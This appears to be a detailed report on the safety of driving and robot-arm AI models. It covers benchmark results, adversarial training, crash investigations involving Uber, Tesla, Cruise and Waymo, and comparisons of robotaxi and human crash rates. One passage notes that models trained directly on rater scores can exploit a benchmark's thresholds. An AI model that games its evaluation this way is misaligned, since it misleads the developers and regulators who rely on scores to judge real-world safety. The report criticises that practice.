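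Comparing plans with recorded driving can rank versions of a single model differently from letting them drive in simulation. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, tested Alpamayo 1.5, which writes out its reasoning before planning a path. Removing the reasoning brought its plans 3.3% closer to recorded driving on their measure. They then let the model drive in 300 simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. Without the reasoning, it passed 243 scenes instead of 252 and caused 21 collisions instead of 13. A developer who used only the recordings would have picked the version that caused more collisions. Seo and Joa ran each scene once, so part of the difference may be luck.

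Their own method adjusts how strongly the reasoning influences each step of planning. It performed best, passing 262 scenes of ten seconds each, but it still caused seven collisions in a total of 50 minutes of simulated driving.

### Good averages with severe failures

NAVSIM scores a plan zero if it hits another road user, leaves the drivable area or goes in the wrong direction. Sural and Rajkumar found that 653 of DiffusionDrive's 12,146 plans, or 5.4%, scored zero, despite its high average of 88.1. They said simple rule-based planners easily avoid such failures, but they did not include one in their comparison.

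Their remedy, DriveSafer, penalises dangerous plans during training. While driving, it also generates small variations on the chosen plan and selects the safest according to a map and the predicted movements of other road users. This nearly halved the number of plans scoring zero, to 340 (2.8%), but raised the average score by only 2.2 points, to 90.3. The other plans averaged about 93 both before and after, so the whole gain came from removing severe failures.

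Most of the improvement was in staying on the road. The number of plans that left the drivable area fell from 448 to 154, while the number that scored zero only for other reasons, such as a collision, fell from 205 to 186. Average scores have risen further since then. *WTR-Drive* (2026) reports an average of 94.66, with 99.06% of plans staying in the drivable area, but about 114 plans in the same 12,146 scenes would still take the car off the road.

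### Waymo's collection of rare scenes

Most recordings contain little except routine driving. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 4,021 rare scenes from Waymo's logs, each 20 seconds long, such as a cyclist losing control or furniture lying in the road. In a sample of 6.4 million miles, automatic rules selected 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the sample.

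The test is open-loop, but Xu and colleagues scored plans using raters' marks instead of distance from the human path. For each scene, trained raters marked three possible paths from 0 to 10. A model's plan gets the mark of a rated path if it is close enough to that path after three and five seconds. The mark falls steeply beyond the permitted distance, so a plan 20% outside the limit gets 6.3 instead of 10. No plan can score below 4, even one that turns right where all three rated paths turn left.

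The best model in the 2025 paper scored 7.986. *DriveMA* (2026) reached 8.079 in May, and Seo and Joa reached 8.135 in October with their adjusted version of Alpamayo. In November, *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored 8.110 using only imitation learning. The top score rose by 0.15 points in about a year, on a scale from 4 to 10. Harder scenes remain a problem. A smaller version of DriveMA scored 8.060 overall but 7.251 on scenes Waymo hand-picked as especially challenging.

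A score of 8.1 is hard to interpret as a measure of safety. Raters start at 10 and usually subtract 2 points for a safety violation, so a plan that copies a path with one violation can score 8. A model could also average 8.1 by scoring 10 in 68% of scenes and 4 in the rest. At speeds above 40 km/h, a plan may end 7 metres beyond a rated path after five seconds and still get full marks. If the rated path stops in front of a pedestrian, a plan that hits the pedestrian could therefore get full marks.

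All ten models that Sun and colleagues compared scored lower in scenes with cyclists than in scenes with pedestrians. Their own model scored 7.854 with cyclists and 8.100 with pedestrians. The cyclist scenes may be harder, so the lower scores do not show that the models protect cyclists less.

Many leading models also train directly on rater scores. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that such training can exploit a benchmark's thresholds and does not replace closed-loop testing. Sun and colleagues' model had the highest rater score in their comparison, but its driving score on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA, was 72.18, compared with 90.58 for the model in *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026). This comparison is rough because the two papers prepared their models differently.

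Results on Bench2Drive also show progress. UniAD, a model from 2023, successfully completed 16% of the benchmark's 220 routes, while Ling and colleagues' model completed 76%. However, models may train on the same kinds of situation that appear in the test, a weakness that Fail2Drive's changed routes expose.

### Training against an attacker

Developers can also train a controller on failures found by a simulated attacker. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes ADV-0, a method in which two learned programs compete in a simulator. One drives a car, while the other, the attacker, controls nearby traffic and searches for realistic movements that lower the driver's reward. As the driver improves, the attacker retrains to find the driver's new weaknesses.

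After this training, the crash rate fell from 35.7% to 26.3% for one learned planner, PlanTF, and from 39.6% to 30.5% for another, SMART. The researchers also trained controllers by reinforcement learning and tested them against several attackers, including some that weren't used in training. Across all the test conditions, these controllers crashed in 24% of runs, compared with 32% for controllers that had practised only on recorded traffic. They also crashed less often in ordinary recorded traffic, in 15.9% of runs rather than 20.9%.

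A driver trained against artificial attackers might learn only to beat those attackers. The researchers therefore selected dangerous scenes from real Waymo recordings, including some in which vehicles came within 0.4 seconds of colliding, and replayed them in the simulator. When other vehicles could react, the driver trained with ADV-0 had a near-miss rate of 63%, compared with 90% for one trained on recorded traffic alone, and its shortest time to a collision averaged 0.99 seconds rather than 0.59. This is better evidence than success against the attacker, because the dangerous situations came from real traffic. But the driver still crashed in about one in six ordinary recorded scenes, so it is far from ready for real streets.

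### Robot arms that memorise the table

Many recent robot arms use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket. LIBERO provides 50 demonstrations of each task in almost the same layout, and its standard test hardly changes that layout. Many models succeed on this test more than 90% of the time.

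Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models, changing one condition at a time. One of the best, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 97.1% of the original tasks. That fell to 59.7% when they moved the camera and 37.2% when the arm started in a different pose, but only to 92.4% with a new background. Success was 81.5% when they reworded the instruction, but this is weak evidence that the model understands language, because on one group of tasks it did about as well with the instruction left blank. When Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and models tended to carry out the original task.

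Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, saw the same behaviour in other models. When they removed the target object, the arm still reached for the object's usual place and closed its gripper on nothing. It made nearly the same movements as before when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters. Models that had scored above 90% mostly fell to around zero when objects moved or the task changed.

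Newer models are much more robust overall, but one that handles some changes well may still fail often under others. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% success across the changes in LIBERO-Plus, up from 51.5% for the method it builds on. The model in *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) raised success with a moved camera from 80.2% to 88.4%, but improved by only 0.3 percentage points when the arm started in a different pose. Another model, in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), succeeded 88.6% of the time with reworded instructions but only 9.8% of the time with a moved camera.

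In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) tried to stop the controller from memorising movements. They generated about 130,000 demonstrations with objects in new places and gave the controller an explicit list of object positions. On LIBERO-PRO tests with moved objects and changed tasks, their model succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 11% for the best earlier model. To check that the model used the list, they swapped the positions of objects in it without changing the camera images. Success on one group of tasks fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, so the model was no longer just replaying a memorised movement. They did not test the new data and the position list separately, so either could account for most of the gain.

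They also found that the software researchers commonly use to run the benchmark can give a model the old instruction while checking whether it has completed the new task. An independent rerun with the correct instructions raised the earlier model's success on changed tasks from 4% to 26%. Using the rerun's figures for both kinds of change would raise that model's average from 11% to about 27%. Singh and Kanjilal's model is still clearly ahead, but this flaw may partly explain some of the published near-zero scores.

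### From test failures to risk on the road

Fail2Drive and the robot-arm tests measure how often a controller fails in a given situation, but not how often it would meet that situation, so their failure rates are not crash rates. A car that fails in half of its encounters with an obstacle will fail on average once every 20,000 miles if it meets the obstacle every 10,000 miles, but only once every 20 million miles if it meets it every 10 million. Researchers also chose many of the changes because they expected them to cause trouble, and some, such as a wall with a road printed on it, are things few drivers will ever meet.

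The research models are also far weaker than the systems that carry passengers. SimLingo failed on about a fifth of Fail2Drive's ordinary routes. These routes average 219 metres, so it failed roughly once per kilometre. Every route contains a staged difficulty, but a robotaxi with a similar record could not have driven millions of miles. Waymo's cars have more sensors, far more training data and a separate check on each planned path. They may share some of SimLingo's weaknesses, but a test of SimLingo cannot show how often those weaknesses would make them fail.

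Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation. They regard robustness in CARLA as necessary, but not sufficient, for robustness on real roads. Whether it is necessary is debatable, since a system trained on real streets might fail in CARLA only because the images look artificial. But that would not explain why PlanT 2.0 could not get past roadworks that had no cones, because it trained in CARLA and received exact positions instead of images.

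## Investigations: what went wrong in individual crashes and recalls

After a crash, investigators can often recover, to the tenth of a second, what a car's sensors recorded and how its software interpreted the data. This lets them identify the part that failed. Two US agencies do most of this work. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for causes and makes non-binding recommendations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for defects, and its investigations can lead to recalls. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update.

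In the best-documented cases, a learned component was rarely the only thing that failed. Human mistakes and rules written by engineers also contributed.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system made a mistake. The NTSB's final report, published in late 2019, reconstructs what the system registered as the car approached at about 44 mph.

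| Seconds before impact | How the system labelled her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Nowhere, or along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
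| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

The Uber car's sensors detected the woman crossing the road in good time. The system kept changing its label for her, and such labels usually come from a trained model. The changing labels alone need not have been fatal, but Uber's engineers had designed the tracking so that each new label started a new object and discarded the old one's past positions. Without those positions, the software could not calculate that she was moving steadily across the road. It predicted her path from the label instead, on the assumption that a vehicle would follow its lane and an unknown object would stay still. Labelling her a pedestrian might not have helped much either, because the design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

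With the half-second delay and braking force assumed earlier for the pedestrian rule, a car at 44 mph needs about 38 metres to stop. At that speed, it covers 38 metres in 1.9 seconds. Uber's car could therefore have stopped in time if its software had correctly predicted the pedestrian's path at any point in the first 3.7 seconds after the radar detected her.

Another hand-written rule made the outcome worse. Uber worried about false alarms, so its software held back hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency, while it checked the hazard and the operator had time to react. That second began 1.2 seconds before impact. When it ended, full braking could no longer prevent the collision, and in that situation the software was designed only to sound a warning and slow the car gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Braking hard at once would not have avoided the crash, but by the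 same arithmetic it would have cut the impact speed to about 30 mph.

The operator had been watching a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while the experimental system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the crash.

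Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history, allow for jaywalkers and brake without the one-second wait. When its engineers replayed the approach, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. It also recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian from 88 metres away, so better perception explains part of the improvement. The crash closely matches Hawke and colleagues' example of a pedestrian walking a bicycle, and it is evidence against hand-written structure as much as against learning.

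### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla also relies on a person to catch its software's mistakes, but that person is an ordinary customer. Despite its name, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system, not an automated driving system, because the driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible. Low sun, fog and dust can blind the cameras it depends on.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in such conditions, including one in Arizona in November 2023 in which a Tesla killed a pedestrian. The agency wanted to know whether the system could detect when visibility was too poor for its cameras and respond properly. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis and extended it to about 3.2 million vehicles. An engineering analysis is more detailed and can lead to a recall, but opening one is not a formal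 finding of a defect. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system had either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or had not warned the driver until immediately before the crash.

If NHTSA is right, Tesla's system still lacked the reliable switch that Abbeel predicted in 2016. A late warning is particularly dangerous when a human is supervising, because a car at 60 mph travels 27 metres a second and a driver who has been relaxing needs a second or two just to understand the problem.

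We can learn little from these crashes about how the same software would perform without a driver. A supervised car generally crashes only when both the system and the driver fail. If the driver brakes in time, there is no crash to investigate, so the system may fail far more often than it crashes. But some drivers probably paid less attention because the system was on, as Uber's operator did, and would have avoided the crash if they had been driving themselves.

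### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, ran robotaxis with nobody at the wheel. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

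Cruise told NHTSA that its software had misread a frontal collision as a side impact. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that analysed the crash for Cruise, found that the software had stopped tracking the woman's position accurately after the first driver hit her, so it worked out the point of contact wrongly. One camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the system detected the legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

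Cruise had designed its robotaxis to pull out of traffic after some collisions and stay where they were after others, and the car's next action followed from that design. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape along the door, since a stationary car at night is a hazard. But the choice depended entirely on the software identifying the type of collision correctly, and pulling over when the car should have stayed put was much more dangerous than the opposite mistake. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

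So the perception failure probably came from learned components, in a scene that hardly any training data would contain, while the plan that then led to the dragging was a design choice. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software to keep a car stationary after a crash like this. It estimated that, without the change, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. This tenfold range gives an idea of how little a company can infer about frequency from one crash, even with all of its own data.

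Cruise's conduct after the crash damaged its business more than the crash itself did. Officials at California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown them the video only up to the car's first stop, and they suspended its driverless permits three weeks later. Cruise maintained that it had played the full video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had tried to play it over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging. The firm found no proof that Cruise intended to deceive regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards them. But Cruise also left the dragging out of a written crash report to NHTSA. In 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that the report was false and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. NHTSA learns of most robotaxi crashes from the companies involved, so omissions like this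 affect crash statistics as well as individual investigations.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers must usually stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, a hinged stop sign on the side of the bus. On 22 September 2025, someone in Atlanta filmed a driverless Waymo car breaking that rule. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street on the right of the bus and stopped. Then it steered around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side.

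NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October based on that one media report. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency reasoned that similar incidents had very likely happened before. By 20 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, which had put cameras on all its buses, had recorded 19 such incidents.

Waymo gave its explanation in December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had features to stop a car from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles, and for some time they had not caused this problem. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car off to clear the way.

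Waymo did not tell NHTSA which of these parts were learned. It describes prediction as part of the trained network in its driving model, so the change of 20 August was probably at least partly a change to a learned component. The features for making way could be learned or hand-written. A change to one behaviour set off a dangerous response in another. Engineers find it hard to rule out such effects when they retrain a network, though hand-written programs can also break this way.

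Koopman argued in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that this account does not match the videos. In many of them, he wrote, the car did not visibly slow down, so it can't have been waiting and then changed course. The district's transport director also said that some cars had not stopped. Waymo attributed only 12 citations to the fault. It also told NHTSA that its engineers had looked into "increased rates" of passing buses in October, which suggests that some cars had been passing them before. It seems likely that the August release made an existing weakness worse, and that Waymo's explanation covers only some of the incidents.

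Koopman suspected that the cause was a move to end-to-end learning, which he expects to do well on ordinary driving but to be hard to control when engineers try to correct rare cases. He presented this as speculation, and Waymo has told NHTSA nothing that confirms it or rules it out. In a second essay, *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he set out a dilemma that holds whatever the cause. If the cars had always passed school buses, Waymo either did not know or did not act. If the behaviour was new, the 100 million miles driven by older versions were no guide to how the current one treated school buses.

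### The fix and what followed it

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to release a fix ahead of the normal schedule. The new software would no longer prioritise keeping out of the way over staying stopped for a bus. Waymo installed it on the fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December it decided to file recall 25E-084, covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update.

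The Austin school district thought the fix had failed. Its lawyers told Waymo in a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), that five of the 19 violations had happened after the company wrote on 5 November that the software was in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m.

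The five violations are weaker evidence than they appear, because some of those cars may not have had the update yet. That explanation is less likely for the later violations. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January. That is five more in roughly five school weeks, or about one a week, compared with the 1.5 a week the district had calculated in November. The numbers are too small to say whether the rate had fallen, but the problem had clearly continued.

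Waymo declined to suspend its service. NHTSA had also asked the company on 24 November, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), whether it had stopped or planned to stop driving at those times, and whether it would file a recall. Waymo said the update had already made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

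In early December the district offered to help, and its transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses of different makes. Waymo brought two cars and ran tests for four hours, with district staff doing whatever the engineers asked. Hafezizadeh said that Waymo's cars committed another two or three violations afterwards. These may have happened before engineers had finished labelling the recordings, retraining the model, testing it and sending it to the fleet, so they do not show that the data were useless. A parking lot also lacks the things that made the real encounters difficult, such as oncoming traffic, side streets and children who have just stepped off the kerb.

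Travis Pickford, an assistant chief in the district's police force, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that about 98% of drivers ticketed for passing a bus that autumn did not get a second ticket. Waymo paid every ticket on time, but its cars kept passing buses. "The Waymos were not learning," he said. A robotaxi fleet should in principle do better than people here, because a fix for one car's mistake can be applied to every car. But engineers must first find the cause and change the software, and until they do, thousands of cars can repeat the mistake.

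### A wrong answer from Michigan

The violation of 12 January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes it from video. At 7:55 on a clear morning, a bus stopped on a four-lane Austin street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

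The Waymo car contacted remote assistance, a service in which a person far away gives a driverless car information or advice while the software continues to drive. The car sent a query about whether this was "a school bus with active signals". While it waited, another human driver passed the bus. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo car passed the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

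The software at first handled the encounter better than several of the people on the street, because it stopped and flagged its uncertainty. The assistant then wrongly answered "No", and the system acted on that answer. The NTSB has not yet said why the assistant was wrong. The picture may have been poor, or the assistant may have been in a hurry. Whatever the reason, a single "No" is a weak basis for letting the car move off when its cameras have picked up something like a stop arm, because waiting needlessly behind an inactive bus delays the car by about a minute, while passing an active one could kill a child.

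Remote assistance therefore removes one source of error but adds another. If, for illustration, a fleet sent 10,000 questions a day and assistants got one in 1,000 wrong, they would give ten wrong answers a day, some of them about children in the road. Training the driving model better would reduce the number of questions but not make the assistants' answers more accurate.

The NTSB is also investigating the other Austin incidents, including one two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route. Koopman expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months.

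### Did the fix work?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, to find out whether the recall had fixed the fault. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo said that every car had the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which is based on the filing, reports that NHTSA has kept the total confidential.

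That finding shows that the fix didn't prevent every incident, but it may still have prevented many. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and some 35 school weeks followed before NHTSA opened the query. If the agency's count covers that whole period, most incidents would fall after the fix even if the weekly number had dropped by 70%, and the fleet was also growing. To measure the improvement, we would need to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered before and after the fix.

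Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If correct, this would be strong evidence of improvement in Austin. At the earlier rate of 1.5 violations a week, the bus cameras there would have caught around 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks since then. It is much weaker evidence for places without such cameras. Koopman pointed out that reports from Atlanta depended on someone happening to see the car. Waymo also says that none of the incidents in the recall led to a collision. In a separate case that NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating, one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026.

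The claim to be better than human drivers is harder to check. In Koopman's rough comparison for Austin, Waymo had 24 violations with about 200 cars, or 12 for every 100 cars, while he put the figure for human drivers at about 1 in 100. But robotaxis drive much more than ordinary cars. NHTSA's figures from October 2025 imply about 1,000 miles a week for each Waymo vehicle, more than four times the distance a typical American car covers. Adjusting for mileage would reduce Koopman's ratio from twelve to about three. Waymo's 24 violations also occurred in less than half a year, and a full year's count would raise the ratio again. The comparison makes it doubtful that the cars beat human drivers that autumn, but it can't show whether they did later, since only a handful of the violations came after the update.

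Other drivers' behaviour does not help us judge either side. Five human-driven cars passed the bus on 12 January, so Waymo's car looks no worse than the others if we count only that morning. Austin's cameras record over 7,000 illegal passes a year, but most drivers never appear in the recordings.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

As with school buses, the problem with construction zones returned after a recall. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites, according to Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. That autumn its cars again entered closed lanes, eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Another car tried to overtake police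 who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and drove briefly onto the shoulder.

California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips across the country. At the end of November, Waymo issued two recalls on the same day, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. One recall was for the closed lanes, which Waymo could not yet fix, so its remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The other was for cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand, a fault that software had already corrected.

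Koopman had recommended this remedy for school buses. He argued that once a company knows its cars get a situation wrong, it should treat that situation as outside the operational design domain until it can show otherwise. The cars could, for example, avoid bus stops at the times when buses use them, which school districts publish. Freeways are easier to avoid than school buses, because they are on maps and a taxi can take another road. A school bus can stop on almost any street, so the car still has to recognise one it meets unexpectedly.

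Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the eleven closed-lane incidents. That count alone is not enough to judge how risky the cars were, because it leaves out the closed lanes they handled correctly. The error rate would be about one in 90 if the cars met 1,000 closed lanes in those six weeks, but about one in 9,000 if they met 100,000. A regulator might reasonably have treated those two cases differently.

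## Crash statistics: driverless fleets compared with human drivers

Crash rates, the number of crashes divided by the distance driven, can help put failures like those in Austin in proportion. Two recent analyses, one by Waymo and one by a research institute funded by American car insurers, found that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers. Their estimates of the difference are far apart in some cities, and neither can yet show whether the cars cause fewer deaths.

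### Waymo's figures through June 2026

Waymo's latest release, announced on 24 September 2026, covers 271.3 million "rider-only" miles, which Waymo defines as miles driven with no human driver in the vehicle. The cars drove these miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares their crashes with the number Waymo would expect from human drivers over the same distance. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

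| Crashes, whoever was at fault | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| Pedestrian crash with an injury | 7 | 93 | 93% fewer |
| Cyclist crash with an injury | 9 | 65 | 86% fewer |
| Motorcycle crash with an injury | 8 | 43 | 82% fewer |

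Three serious crashes is a small number, and chance could easily have made it one or six. If crashes occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for the true average is 0.6 to 8.8. Even the upper end of that range is 85% below 58, and the lower end is 99% below.

### How Waymo estimates the human rate

Waymo starts with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where its cars operate. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven relatively little. It then counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and then collides with someone else's car also has one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Using crashes per mile for the human drivers would make the robotaxi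 look twice as dangerous, even though its rate of crashed vehicles is the same as theirs.

NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate based on police reports by about 47% (1/0.68). Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious-injury or airbag-deployment crashes, so those comparisons probably make human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

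The last adjustment allows for where the cars drive. Waymo divides each city into small areas and calculates

H = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

where h is the human crash rate in an area and w is the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If Waymo's cars drive 80% of their miles downtown, the benchmark is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2, even if most human driving happens in the suburbs. Waymo can't match the time of day in the same way, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. Human crash rates are higher late at night, so a taxi service that is busy at night may face harder conditions than its benchmark assumes.

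### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published its comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), in July 2026. It used the crash reports that companies have had to file since 2021 under NHTSA's Standing General Order. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed incidents that happened off public roads, that involved a person driving, or that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car, which left 736 usable reports.

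For most of the order's history, companies had to report even trivial contact, which human drivers rarely report. The researchers therefore read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes (22%). Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. The human figures cover crashes that drivers reported to the police in the same urban areas, again excluding freeways.

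| Area | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% more |
| Total | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |

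The Austin result has little meaning because it depends on so few crashes. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) rounds it to 4% more crashes than human drivers, but a difference of one crash would have changed that to 48% fewer or 55% more. Waymo's newer figures for Austin cover 21 million miles and show 84% fewer injury crashes. The overall result is much more reliable. More than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, but weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city changes the reduction only from 68% to 67%.

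Waymo's cars were especially good at not running into the vehicle ahead. In two-vehicle crashes, they hit the back of another vehicle twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo car 13 times, which is 40% below the human rate, but that difference could be due to chance. In Waymo's own data, rear-end crashes account for 88 of the 183 injury crashes, and their rate was only 48% below the human one, probably because a car has much less control over the driver behind it.

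Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, so Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements against signs of police involvement in the reports. These appeared in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest. Many crashes they counted against Waymo may therefore never have reached the police, in which case their estimate overstates Waymo's police-reported crashes.

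Their analysis is independent, but the data are less so, because Waymo supplied the mileage and reported its own crashes. Teoh and Kidd have also written guidelines for such studies with Waymo researchers. Cruise's false report to NHTSA shows that a company can leave important details out of a report. Concealing a whole injury crash would be harder, since the police, hospitals and the other driver would usually know about it.

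### Why San Francisco differs so much

Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, while IIHS found 35% fewer crashes there. Part of the gap exists because the two figures cover different kinds of crash.

| San Francisco | Waymo's cars, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes (IIHS) | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer |
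| Injury crashes (IIHS) | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% fewer |
| Injury crashes (Waymo) | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer |

For injury crashes alone, the two reductions are 76% and 90%. Waymo reports a higher injury rate for its own cars than IIHS does, partly because Waymo counts any alleged injury, while IIHS usually left out people who complained of pain and then walked away. The two differ more on human drivers, whose injury rate is more than five times as high in Waymo's benchmark as in IIHS's.

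Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains only a little of this difference, since it would raise IIHS's human rate for San Francisco from 1.27 to about 1.9. The same correction would raise IIHS's rates for Phoenix and Los Angeles to 1.96 and 2.54, very close to the 1.95 and 2.49 that Waymo uses, so San Francisco must differ for some other reason.

The most likely reason is geography. During the IIHS study, Waymo's cars stayed roughly within San Francisco, but the human figures cover the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's weighting gives more influence to dense districts, where crash rates are generally higher. The official mileage for the area also rose by 29% in 2024, which Teoh and colleagues suspect may be a data error. Comparing drivers on the same streets is fairer, so the IIHS study probably understates Waymo's advantage in San Francisco. Still, the human benchmark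 changes so much with the choice of boundary that it is less certain than its confidence interval suggests.

### Which crashes and which drivers to compare

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who has advised NHTSA, published estimates in which robotaxis crashed more often than human drivers. Her critics objected that companies had to report scrapes that human drivers ignore. The IIHS data show how much the comparison depends on which crashes are counted. Before the researchers sorted the reports by severity, the data included 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars, or 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% above the human rate of 4.06. After sorting, the crash rate for the same cars and miles was 68% below the human rate.

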